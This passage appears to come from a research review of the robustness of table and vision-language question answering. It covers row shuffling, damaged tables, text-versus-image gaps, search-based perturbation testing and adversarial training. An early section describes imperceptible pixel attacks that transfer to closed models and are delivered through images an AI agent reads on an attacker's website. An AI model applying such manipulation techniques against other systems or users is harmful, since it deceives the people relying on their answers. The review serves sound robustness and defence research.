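This test is also fairly simple, and a low loss wouldn't show that closed models are safe. *Beyond Random Starts* describes stronger attacks that match an image to a chosen target in several open encoders at once, so the change depends less on any one encoder. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) develops such an attack specifically for closed models.

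### Access and precision in practice

Zini and colleagues argue that an attacker needs access only to the image encoder, and that developers have published many encoders. They are responding to a common objection that these attacks need more access than a real attacker would have. The encoder is also a small part of the system, with between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in their four models, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the 3-billion one. The argument is convincing for products built on open models, but less so for a company that trains its own encoder and keeps it private.

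The computation required is a weaker obstacle. According to *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), attacks through several encoders take hundreds of steps, each of which runs every encoder forwards and backwards. That is a lot of computation for thousands of images but manageable for one that matters, and an attack like QAVA does it once for all later questions about the image.

A more serious problem for the attacker is that the model must receive almost exactly the pixel values in the altered file, and websites and apps routinely resize and compress images. When Xu, Luo and Liu applied JPEG compression to images altered by up to 2/255, LLaVA's accuracy recovered from 45% to 68%, still well below the original 86%. An attacker who expects compression could also allow for it or make larger changes. If someone photographs a scoreboard with their own phone, the attacker has no file to alter. *When Surfaces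 Lie* (2026) instead uses distortions that resemble wrinkles in a surface. These also caused wrong answers, but they aren't limited to changes too small to see.

The attack is therefore most realistic when the attacker supplies the image, for example as the owner of a website that an AI agent reads. The attacker could also write misleading words on the image, which requires no gradients and is more likely to survive compression. The main reason to change pixels instead is to keep people from noticing. This matters to fraudsters, but hidden changes also have protective uses. *Beyond Random Starts* mentions making CAPTCHAs harder for AI systems to solve and protecting the privacy of faces in photographs.

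## Reordering, renaming and damaging tables

An attacker can usually reorder all the rows of a table without changing any facts. If the medal table lists Suvania first and Norland last, Norland still has nine gold medals. But shuffling a passage's sentences can separate a "he" from the person it refers to, and rearranging the parts of a photograph changes which objects are next to each other.

Zhao and colleagues excluded questions that depend on row order, such as "what is the last region listed on the table?", from RobuT's shuffling tests. *FREB-TQA* filters out such questions with a list of telltale words, but a word list can't catch every case. If a table lists champions from earliest to latest but has no year column, shuffling its rows would change the answer to "Who won after Estmark?", even though the question doesn't mention rows. With a year column, the answer would stay the same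 because each year moves with its row.

### A program that takes the top row

A system's answer can depend on row order even when the correct answer doesn't. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", Neural Programmer dropped the last row and returned the nation in the first remaining row. On the invented medal table, this program gives the correct answer, Norland. The next table compares it with two other programs under every possible order of the three rows.

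| Order of rows | Drop last row, take first | Drop last row, find most gold | Find most gold in all rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland, Estmark, Suvania | Norland ✓ | Norland ✓ | Norland ✓ |
| Norland, Suvania, Estmark | Norland ✓ | Norland ✓ | Norland ✓ |
| Estmark, Norland, Suvania | Estmark ✗ | Norland ✓ | Norland ✓ |
| Estmark, Suvania, Norland | Estmark ✗ | Estmark ✗ | Norland ✓ |
| Suvania, Norland, Estmark | Suvania ✗ | Norland ✓ | Norland ✓ |
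| Suvania, Estmark, Norland | Suvania ✗ | Estmark ✗ | Norland ✓ |

All three programs are right on the original table, so they would get the same score on a test set of sorted tables. In a randomly shuffled table of 20 nations, the first program would be right 5% of the time and the second 95%. The difference grows with the size of the table.

When Mudrakarta and colleagues ran Neural Programmer on altered versions of the WikiTableQuestions validation tables, without retraining it, accuracy fell by almost a third, from 33.5% to 23%. They took the altered tables from a 2016 study by Pasupat and Liang instead of shuffling the rows themselves, so some of the loss may come from changes other than row order.

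### RobuT's changes to headers, rows and columns

RobuT tests structural changes one at a time. According to the paper, it contains 143,477 pairs of original and altered examples, but the counts for its three source datasets add up to 138,149. The sources are WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL and SQA, which breaks harder questions into sequences of simpler ones. Of the ten kinds of change, two rename headers, five alter rows or columns, two reword the question and one combines several of the others.

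Fifteen graduate students made the changes that required judgement. They renamed column headers using synonyms, such as "second place" for "runner-up", or common abbreviations. In the medal table, they might have renamed "Gold" as "First places" or "G". They also split compound columns and removed columns that a reader could work out from the rest, such as a ranking that follows from total points.

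The next table gives accuracy on WikiTableQuestions before and after each structural change, with robustness accuracy in brackets. Results for added columns appear with the other distractors in an earlier section.

| Change | TAPAS | TAPEX | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers replaced by synonyms | 44.7% → 38.5% (81.1%) | 54.3% → 48.4% (84.6%) | 41.7% → 39.9% (90.7%) |
| Headers abbreviated | 43.4% → 35.1% (76.1%) | 50.4% → 44.3% (83.7%) | 41.5% → 39.2% (93.8%) |
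| Rows shuffled | 48.0% → 40.6% (74.8%) | 56.9% → 45.7% (71.7%) | 42.9% → 38.5% (90.2%) |
| Columns shuffled | 45.7% → 42.5% (86.5%) | 54.4% → 48.5% (81.4%) | 40.9% → 40.0% (93.3%) |
| Columns split | 50.9% → 42.5% (73.4%) | 61.2% → 47.8% (71.4%) | 43.1% → 37.4% (81.4%) |
| Columns removed | 47.9% → 45.2% (91.0%) | 56.7% → 54.4% (94.6%) | 42.4% → 41.9% (97.0%) |

These models date from 2020 to 2022, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The GPT-3 figures are also rough, because Zhao and colleagues tested it on only 200 examples per change. Its 4.4-point drop after row shuffling is a net loss of about nine correct answers.

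TAPEX reads a table as a line of text and has no special components for rows and columns, which may be why shuffling rows hurt it so much. The training data probably made this worse. Zhao and colleagues found that questions in WikiTableQuestions often draw on the first three or last two rows, so a model can learn to favor those positions. Judging by TAPEX's robustness accuracy, shuffling also turned about five answers in 100 from wrong to right, perhaps by moving the relevant rows into positions the model favors. TableFormer, a variant of TAPAS that largely ignores absolute order, lost only 0.1 points.

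The most damaging change depends on the questions. On WikiTableQuestions, TAPEX lost 11.2 points when rows were shuffled and 5.9 when headers were replaced with synonyms. On WikiSQL, it lost 5.5 points from shuffling and 14.8 from synonyms. WikiSQL's simpler questions probably depend more on matching words to headers, as the results for reworded questions also suggest. WikiTableQuestions has more comparisons and "first" or "last" questions, and row order offers a shortcut to their answers.

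GPT-3 kept more of its correct answers than the other two models under every change in the table, but that advantage disappeared when annotators split columns in the other two datasets. All three models then kept between 56% and 62% of their correct answers. The scoring may explain some of this. When "Score" is split into two columns, a model asked for the score must rejoin two cells, and exact match gives no credit for "3 and 1" if the answer key has "3–1". A model that understands the new table could therefore still be marked wrong.

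### Finding a single cell

A wrong answer on RobuT may come from finding the wrong cell or from making a mistake in the calculation afterwards. *FREB-TQA* separates the two by running its structural tests only on questions whose answer is in one cell. It has 6,489 of these, with ten altered tables for each. Besides shuffling everything, it moves just the row with the answer to the top, middle or bottom of the table, or the column with the answer to the front or back. It also transposes tables, so that rows become columns:

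| Nation | Norland | Estmark | Suvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Silver | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Bronze | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The tests covered TAPEX and OmniTab, which generate answers directly, and two language models, GPT-3.5 and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They also included two pipeline systems, which work in steps. TAPAS selects cells and an operation, and Binder has GPT-3.5 write a query, which a program then runs. Accuracy fell substantially when the columns changed order or when the answer was near the bottom of the table. Moving a single row isolates the effect of position better than shuffling because the other rows stay in the same order.

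Zhou and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with *FREB-TQA*, summarise its results as showing that pipeline systems coped best with changes of position and that language models were more vulnerable to shuffling. RobuT does not necessarily contradict this, although GPT-3 withstood shuffled rows far better than TAPAS did on WikiTableQuestions. About 93% of the single-cell questions in *FREB-TQA* come from WikiSQL, where TAPAS and GPT-3 had nearly the same robustness accuracy in RobuT's row-shuffling test, 91.1% and 92.3%. RobuT also had no system like Binder, and a language model could be more stable than a small fine-tuned system but less stable than a query that looks up columns by name.

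Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models*, tested the same ability with even simpler questions. Their benchmark, StructQA, has 7,500 questions about 500 tables. Its five tasks include finding the value at a given row number and column name, and listing all the different values in a column. The researchers shuffled rows and columns and measured "robustness", the share of answers that stayed consistent. Robustness was below 40% for Llama2-7B, GPT-3.5 and TableLlama, a model trained specifically on tables, but higher for GPT-4.

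Row order only partly explains that low figure. Llama2-7B answered just 8.6% of the original questions correctly without further training, and TableLlama 6.5%. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't count as a successful attack. Three of the five tasks also give a row number in the question. If the value in row 2 is Estmark's before a shuffle and Suvania's afterwards, the model should change its answer. The test is fair for such questions only if each row keeps its original number or the answer key changes.

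GPT-4.1 scored 60.3% on the original StructQA tables and DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.5%, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.8% on the seemingly harder WikiTableQuestions. Memorised answers might have raised the WikiTableQuestions score. The StructQA scores may also be low because finding a row by number, which a one-line program can do, is awkward for a model that reads a table as text and has to keep count. Zhou and colleagues describe research in which language models located a cell by counting the separators between cells.

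### Damage that a reader could repair

Shuffling leaves every fact in place, so a model should simply ignore it. Damage to a table poses the opposite problem, because a model that takes every cell at face value will go wrong. Suppose the gold column of the medal table slips down by one row while someone copies it from a document:

| Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | | 4 | 6 |
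| Estmark | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Suvania | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| | 4 | | |

Estmark has the most gold medals if the table is read literally. But a careful reader would notice the gap at the top of the column and the stray 4 at the bottom, move the column back up and answer Norland.

Dutta and colleagues tested whether models do this with 506 damaged tables made from 316 WikiTableQuestions tables. Four of the nine kinds of damage affect the contents, for instance by swapping "5" for "S" or decimal points for commas, and the other five affect the layout. None of them changes the right answer. A program produced 3,891 candidates, and Claude Opus 4.5 rejected those that couldn't be repaired or whose damage didn't affect the calculation. Human annotators then checked the remaining 640. The tables are therefore much harder than randomly damaged ones, where the error would often be in a cell that the question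 doesn't need. The annotators judged the tables but didn't take the test, so their work doesn't provide a human score for comparison.

Each model answered first with no hint that anything was wrong, then with instructions to look for damage and deal with it. The next table shows accuracy when models received the input table as text, as a file they could open only by running code, or in both forms.

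| Model and input | Undamaged | Damaged | Damaged, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, text | 81.4% | 60.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4, file with code | 84.0% | 64.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4, text and code | 84.0% | 65.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text | 88.0% | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, file with code | 88.3% | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text and code | 87.6% | 78.9% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, text | 74.7% | 55.3% | 56.0% |
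| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, text and code | 53.7% | 22.0% | 22.7% |

According to the abstract, even GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 reach "only 68%" on damaged tables. This figure matches their average over ten settings, including tables shown as images, but Opus did considerably better in its best setting.

The best models repaired some of the damage without being warned, since Opus with text and code lost only 8.7 points. They also missed much that they could have fixed, since the warning recovered about two-thirds of Opus's loss and about half of GPT-5.4's. The instructions also covered how to handle damage, so the recovery wasn't purely due to noticing it. The warning made almost no difference for the two open models in the table, so failing to notice the damage can't have been their main problem.

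The results also don't show how warned models perform on undamaged tables. A model warned about errors might "correct" an unusual but accurate value, and anyone adding such a warning to every prompt would need to know how often that happens.

Some kinds of damage were far harder than others. These are the results with text and code, without and with the warning:

| Damage | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
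|---|---|---|
| Columns shifted up or down | 36.1% → 36.1% | 52.5% → 57.4% |
| Rows shifted left or right | 73.2% → 91.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Separate entries merged | 56.8% → 65.3% | 67.4% → 74.7% |
| One entry split into several | 93.6% → 90.3% | 87.1% → 93.6% |
| Footnote markers inserted | 68.2% → 63.6% | 77.3% → 81.8% |
| Look-alike characters | 64.4% → 79.2% | 79.2% → 91.1% |
| Stray characters | 89.5% → 94.7% | 94.7% → 94.7% |
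| Labels that don't fit the values | 53.1% → 68.8% | 75.0% → 81.3% |
| Decimal and thousands marks swapped | 74.3% → 85.7% | 90.0% → 91.4% |

The contrast between the two kinds of shift makes sense in the medal table. If Norland's row slides one cell to the right, the word "Norland" appears under "Gold", where it obviously doesn't belong. If the gold column slides down, every number is still under the right header and looks plausible. The only signs of the error are the gap and the leftover number, and a model has to compare whole columns to interpret them. Dutta and colleagues also found that models tend to treat damaged entries as noise and discard them. Here that would mean dropping Norland for having no gold count and the last row for having no nation, which leaves Estmark as the winner.

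The figures for individual kinds of damage come from few tables, about 61 for column shifts and 22 for footnotes. GPT-5.4's apparent decline on footnotes after the warning is a difference of one table.

### Finding errors and fixing them

A model can fail on a damaged table because it fails to detect the error or because it handles it incorrectly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, studied these two problems separately, using a benchmark with five kinds of error: missing values, bad values, outliers, inconsistent formats and logical contradictions.

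Only some errors matter for a given question. If $E$ is the set of cells with errors and $D$ the set of cells that can affect the answer, the critical cells are

$$C = E \cap D$$

Suppose the medal table gives Norland 90 gold medals and leaves out Suvania's bronze count. For a question about Norland's gold medals, only the cell containing 90 is critical. A critical row is any row with at least one critical cell, and a model passes the discovery test if it names all the critical rows. The test doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that listed every row would get full marks.

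In the first experiment, the researchers asked three models to find the errors in 60 tables. They moved the critical rows up and down as a block without changing any cell, which gave 900 versions for each model. For the 59 tables with more than one critical row, they also compared placing those rows close together with spreading them out, keeping their average position the same. The table shows how often a model found every critical row when it read the table without running code.

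| Model | Errors near the top | Errors near the bottom | Effect of spreading errors out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | −16.2 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | −9.6 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | −7.9 points |

Row order therefore affects current models even when the task is to find errors. The direction of the effect is surprising, because *FREB-TQA* found that older systems did worse when the answer was near the bottom. The tasks and the training both differ. Small systems fine-tuned on Wikipedia questions may have learned to favour the top rows, while a language model may more easily use rows it has read recently. Letting the models inspect the table with code reduced the effect of position but didn't remove it.

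The second experiment tested whether models did better when they did not have to find the errors themselves. On 154 human-reviewed tables, each model answered from the original table, a version with every critical cell labelled as an error, and a version that reviewers had repaired. The labels changed accuracy little. With code available, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on the repaired tables than on the labelled ones.

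Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing where the errors are isn't enough. They are probably right, since a model that sees a label on "90" still has to decide whether to change it to 9 or leave Norland out. But the labels themselves may account for part of the gap. The researchers put them inside the cells, around the original values, so a labeled column no longer contains only numbers. Code that sorts or adds up such a column can fail unless the model cleans it first. A separate list of the error locations would have avoided this and might have helped the models more.

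### Programs and plain reading

The results so far suggest that a program and a model reading the table as text have different weaknesses. For the medal question, they would respond to each change roughly as follows:

| Change | Program run on the table | Model reading the table as text |
|---|---|---|
| Rows shuffled | Safe if it compares values, wrong if it takes a fixed row | May lose track, because the same facts arrive in a new order |
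| Columns shuffled | Safe if it refers to columns by name | May match a number to the wrong header |
| "Gold" renamed "First places" | An old query fails, but a model can write a new one | Must connect the question to the new header |
| Rows and columns swapped | Finds no column called "Gold" | Has all the information, in an unfamiliar layout |
| Gold column shifted down | Returns Estmark without an error message | Has the gap in view, but often overlooks it |

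A program that finds columns by their headers still works when the columns are reordered, but renaming the headers or transposing the table can break it. The risk depends largely on whether the program was written before or after the change. A saved query that a company runs every month will return an error if "Gold" becomes "First places", whereas a model that is given the new header before writing its query only has to treat the two terms as equivalent. Zhou and colleagues report that treating tables as databases works better than having a language model read them directly, provided the tables have a clear structure.

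Dutta and colleagues found that access to code raised Opus's accuracy on damaged tables from 72.5% to 78.9%, but left its accuracy on undamaged ones almost unchanged. A query doesn't detect damage on its own, but a model that can run code can also use it to inspect a column, spot a value that isn't a number and repair it before calculating. The warning helped GPT-5.4 by 9.1 points with text and code but only 3.4 with text alone. This fits the explanation, because sliding a long column back into place is easy in code and laborious in prose.

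Seeing the table as text also helped in some cases. Opus scored 3.8 points higher on damaged tables when it had both the text and the code than when it had to open the file with code alone. But when columns were shifted up or down, it did better without the text, scoring 57.4% against 52.5%. With the warning, the gap widened to 70.5% against 57.4%. There were only about 61 such tables, so these gaps amount to three and eight tables. Without a preview, a model may have to examine the file more carefully before it writes anything, which would make it more likely to notice that the columns no longer line up.

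## Comparing text and images within one model

Shuffling rows lowered the accuracy of the table model TAPEX by 11 points, and tiny pixel changes lowered that of LLaVA-1.5 by 42 points. These results don't show that images are easier to attack than tables, because the tests used different models and questions, and no common unit relates a moved row to a slightly brighter pixel. Most comparisons between modalities (forms of input, such as text or images) have the same problems. Even when Bae and colleagues put distractors into images and questions for the same models, the distractors differed in relevance.

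Some experiments show one model the same content as text and as an image, which removes part of the problem. Others damage the image, the text or both, and limit the total damage.

### The same question in two forms

For *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) took 1,500 questions from existing benchmarks and turned the text of each question into an image. Each of 1,000 questions is also about a separate picture, which stays the same in both versions. The other 500 test general knowledge and have no picture. The researchers used typesetting software to keep code and formulas legible. A vision-language model then checked the images, and people reviewed those it rated poorly.

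They tested more than 30 models. The accuracy a model loses when the same words arrive as an image is called its modality gap. (The term also refers to the distance between image and text representations inside a model, which is a different matter.)

| Model | Question as text | Question as image | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 |
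| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5% | 28.5% | 31.0 |

A larger size does not protect a model, since MiMo lost almost nothing while a model more than 30 times as large lost 13.7 points. Across 18 models, the average gap was 15.2 points for questions without a picture and 10.5 points for questions with one. Liu and colleagues think the picture helps a model make sense of words it has misread. A model can also guess some answers from the picture alone, which would reduce the gap.

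Hard-to-read lettering widens the gap. For GLM-4.1V-9B, the gap was 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 with very small type and 9.2 with a font that imitates handwriting. Larger type almost closed the gap.

The gap between a model's text and image scores also depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the general-knowledge test that apparently supplied the VISTA-Bench questions that have no pictures. Its accuracy fell only 1.4 points, from 92.3% with text to 90.9% with images. On the VISTA-Bench questions it fell 13 points, from 83.2% to 70.2%. The text scores also differ, so the two teams must have chosen different questions or prompted the model differently.

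Results on real documents vary even more. When Sun and colleagues replaced SQuAD passages with screenshots of Wikipedia pages, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5% to 71.7%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 80.0% to 83.5%. On questions about scientific articles, all five models did better with images of the pages than with text. Sun and colleagues suggest that such pages resemble the models' training data. But the images covered only the relevant pages, so the models may also have had less to search through.

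### Tables as images

Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *TableVista*, tested how much a table's appearance matters. They made ten images for each of 3,000 questions and asked 29 models to answer without showing any working. Here are the results for three of the models:

| Version of the table | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 73.6% | 55.5% | 45.9% |
| Scientific paper | 72.2% | 54.5% | 46.8% |
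| Spreadsheet | 71.9% | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| Varied fonts and colours | 72.0% | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Speckles, low resolution, tilt or watermarks | 70.8% | 51.1% | 43.2% |
| Faded gridlines and warping | 70.4% | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| Split into separate blocks | 68.8% | 50.5% | 39.9% |
| Some cells hidden | 84.8% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Question inside the image, as a screenshot | 69.4% | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| Question inside the image, as a simulated phone photo | 67.3% | 54.0% | 20.7% |

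The style of the table hardly mattered, and ordinary image damage lowered these models' scores by at most 4.4 points compared with the web version. Splitting the table lowered scores more, probably because a model then has to match rows and headers across the gaps. Moving the question into the image lowered Gemma's score by 16.5 points, and the camera effects lowered it by another 8.7. Qwen did slightly better with the question inside the image.

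Hiding cells raised every score in the table, which Yang and colleagues attribute to less clutter. But they always left enough cells visible to answer the question, so hiding the others can also prevent mistakes. For example, hiding the silver and bronze counts in the medal table stops a model from mistakenly adding up all the medals and answering Estmark.

All ten versions are images, so these results don't measure the modality gap. Dutta and colleagues come closer to measuring it, because they gave models the same damaged tables as text and as images. The damage included shifted columns and look-alike characters. The next table shows accuracy when the models could not run code.

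| Model | Undamaged: text / image | Damaged: text / image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4% / 70.4% | 60.9% / 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 85.9% | 72.5% / 63.1% |

Using an image instead of text lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 11 points on undamaged tables but by fewer than 3 on damaged ones. Opus showed the opposite pattern, losing 2 points on undamaged tables and 9 on damaged ones. Dutta and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy on damaged tables by accuracy on undamaged ones. By that measure, GPT-5.4 is more robust with images (83%) than with text (75%), even though it answered more questions about damaged tables correctly with text. The ratio is higher for images because GPT-5.4 scored poorly on images of undamaged tables.

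The paper also reports that images are a greater disadvantage when the damage affects a table's layout than when it affects the contents. This holds for Opus, which scored 11.8 points lower with images than with text on layout damage and 6.6 points lower on content damage. It does not hold for GPT-5.4, for which the differences were 1.5 and 3.7 points.

Whether a table works better as text or as an image may also depend on the task. *Texts or Images?* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of models and found that the better format varied with question difficulty and table size. *ViTaB-A* (2026) compares images of tables with two text formats, but it tests whether models can cite the right cells, not whether they answer correctly.

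### Reading errors and reasoning errors

If a model looks at the medal scoreboard and answers "Estmark", the answer alone doesn't show which mistake it made. It may have misread Norland's 9 as a 4, or it may have read every number correctly and then added up all the medals.

Sun and colleagues tried to separate the two by having each model copy out the text in an image, then answer from its own copy in a new request. If accuracy recovers, the model must have been able to read the image. They used school mathematics problems, with these results:

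| Model | Problem as text | Problem as image | Model's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |

Qwen3-VL could clearly read the problems, so its low score with images must have another cause. Its responses averaged 618 characters with text and only 32 with images, which suggests that it answered the image versions without working through them. Sun and colleagues then trained the model's language component and left the image encoder unchanged. Accuracy on images rose to 92.7%, so the encoder must already have been passing on the necessary information.

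Copying the text first helps isolate reading, but it can also affect scores in other ways. InternVL3 scored higher from its own copy than from the original text, probably because the new request prompted it to reason more. GPT-5.2 lost 28 points when it copied the text first, although it could answer almost perfectly from the image. The form of the request can also greatly affect scores. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the image contained both the instruction and the problem, but 4.5% when the instruction came as text and only the problem was in the image.

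Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 errors by type. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors with images and 11.1% of those with text, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They conclude that images do not impair a model's knowledge or logic. But these are shares of all errors, so a model that makes twice as many errors with images also makes twice as many reasoning errors if their share stays the same.

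van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, counted only questions whose text a model had transcribed correctly. They gave each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to all three versions 90.3% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 71.3% of the time. Reading errors therefore seem unlikely to explain all the inconsistency, though a model that transcribes a number correctly when asked to might still misread it while solving the problem. Some answers would also change after any alteration to the prompt, and a comparison with reworded text would show how many.

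This filter may explain why two studies seem to disagree about fonts. Sun and colleagues found that the font could change accuracy by up to 47 points, with the largest losses from handwriting. van Sprang and colleagues found no effect of font once they had excluded transcription errors. Both results make sense if unusual lettering mainly affects how well a model reads the text.

Another option is to have a separate program transcribe the image and give the model the resulting text. In VISTA-Bench, this reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's gap from 6.8 points to 3.1. Liu and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that models process pixels and text differently. That doesn't follow, because the model received text in both cases. The remaining gap more likely comes from transcription mistakes or lost formatting.

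Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that most mistakes on TableVista are not simple reading errors. When GPT-5.4 reasoned step by step about the same images, its average accuracy rose from 72.1% to 95.6%. Reasoning can't make illegible numbers legible, so illegibility can't account for most of the original errors. The researchers also examined 100 errors by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, and attributed only 4% to text recognition alone. That figure may be too low, because in one error they classified as a failure to align cells, the model found the right row but misread 11.8 as 15.8.

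### Damaging the image, the prompt or both

*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) introduces MoST, a method for comparing damage to images with damage to text. The models had to draw boxes around named objects in photographs, so the results bear on question answering only indirectly.

MoST has twelve kinds of image damage, including blur, fog and compression, and eight kinds of text damage. It can misspell "pepper" as "pebper", replace "elephant" with "pachyderm" or "ella font", or add irrelevant text. Each kind has a severity between 0 and 1, and a budget limits the total severity to 1, whether the damage affects the image, the prompt or both. A search program repeatedly combines and adjusts the most promising changes, using only the model's outputs. It has three objectives:

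1. Make the model's boxes overlap less with the correct ones.
2. Keep the pixel values close to the original.
3. Keep the prompt's meaning close to the original, as judged by a separate language model.

The overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The search can stop once the overlap is at most 0.25 and both changes are below set limits. The image limit is a root-mean-square difference of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The search can therefore do plainly visible damage to the image, unlike the gradient attacks that hide their changes.

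The next table shows how often the attack caused a failure on photographs with a single object. A failure could be a badly placed box, no box or a reply in an invalid format.

| Model | Image only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Nemotron3 Nano Omni-30B | 20.8% | 100% | 84.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.1% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 84.6% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

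Qwen and Nemotron were far more sensitive to changes in the prompt than to changes in the image, while InternVL and Kimi often failed with either. Kimi's failures were mostly invalid replies. If only badly placed or missing boxes count, no attack on Kimi succeeded more than 15.4% of the time in this comparison. About half of Qwen's failures with altered prompts were replies without any boxes, which may sometimes be reasonable, since a model asked to find an "ella font" could fairly report that there isn't one.

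The test also excluded photographs that a model couldn't handle before they were damaged. This removed 4% of the single-object photographs for Nemotron but 68% for InternVL, so the models were not tested on the same photographs.

### Putting pixels and words on one scale

Weissl and colleagues gave image and text damage the same budget, but they acknowledge that equal severities aren't equivalent. A severity of 0.5 might mean moderate fog in an image or frequent misspellings in a prompt, and they chose both ranges. If they had allowed thicker fog, Qwen might have looked more sensitive to images. Comparisons between models are safer because every model faces the same ranges. For example, image damage caused far more failures in InternVL than in Qwen.

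The researchers also combine the harm to the model and the size of the change into one score. If $T_0$ is the overlap before an attack and $T_M$ the overlap after it, the score is

$$\text{SWTD}=\frac{T_0-T_M}{T_0}\,(1-\bar a)$$

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. $\bar a$ is the average size of the change, from 0 to 1, across the inputs the attack altered. For images, the size of a change is one minus a standard measure of visual similarity. For text, it is an edit distance, roughly the proportion of characters changed. A change of 0.1 in an image counts the same in the average as a change of 0.1 in text.

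Neither measure captures meaning. By edit distance, swapping "gold" for "silver" in the medal question is a smaller change than faithfully rewording the whole question.

Averaging also favours attacks on both inputs. Suppose two attacks each lower the overlap from 0.8 to 0.2, and both make the same edit to the prompt:

| Attack | Image change | Text change | Average | SWTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
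| Prompt only | none | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.525 |
| Same prompt edit, plus a tiny image change | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The second attack changes more and does no extra harm, but it gets a better score. This way of scoring partly explains why Weissl and colleagues found that attacks on both inputs never scored significantly worse than attacks on one. It doesn't explain another of their findings, that in 12 of 16 combinations of model and scene type, attacks on both inputs needed significantly smaller text edits than attacks on the prompt alone.

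People can check whether the damaged inputs still make sense. Weissl and colleagues collected 2,976 judgements from people who either drew the boxes themselves or rejected the task as unclear. People accepted between 60% and 76% of the tasks, depending on which model the attack had targeted. On accepted tasks, their boxes had an average overlap with the correct boxes of 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. People still did better than the models when every rejection was counted as zero overlap.

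The check also weakens the finding about Qwen's sensitivity to text. People rejected 21.6% of the tasks made for Qwen because the prompt was unclear, and only 11.5% because of the image. Some of the attacks on its prompts may therefore have succeeded by making the request unintelligible. People also often disagreed about which tasks were clear enough. The reported agreement score of 0.2 means two people made the same choice about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

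Human scores could also provide a fairer scale. Researchers could measure people's accuracy before and after each kind of damage, then choose amounts of fog and misspelling that lower it equally. If the misspellings then lowered a model's accuracy more than the fog did, the model would be more sensitive to text damage than to image damage, relative to people. The MoST study can't provide this scale because its participants worked only with damaged inputs.

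## What defences achieve for each kind of input

A defence can work well against the attack its designers used and fail when an attacker changes a detail. A good evaluation therefore also tests the defence against a variant of the attack and, if the method allows it, on another kind of input, but few studies do both.

### Training on attacks

The most direct defence is to add attacked examples, with their correct answers, to the training data. Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF, a 2017 reading system. They added a distracting sentence to every training passage, using the first three steps of AddSent and leaving out the crowd workers' corrections because of the cost. They then trained the system from scratch on the original and altered passages together.

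They also tested the result with a variant of the attack, AddSentMod, which puts the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses new false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for questions about people. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test passages | Ordinary training | Training with AddSent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
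| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Jia and Liang suspect that the retrained system had learned only to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. The last sentence of every altered training passage was the distractor, so these two rules were enough, and the system never had to learn that a sentence about NBC can't answer a question about ABC.

AddSentMod changes both the position of the distractor sentence and the false answers. Wang and Bansal (2018) tested each change separately on a stronger version of BiDAF in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They also tested a new kind of training data, AddSentDiverse, which inserts the distractor at a random point and takes each false answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer.

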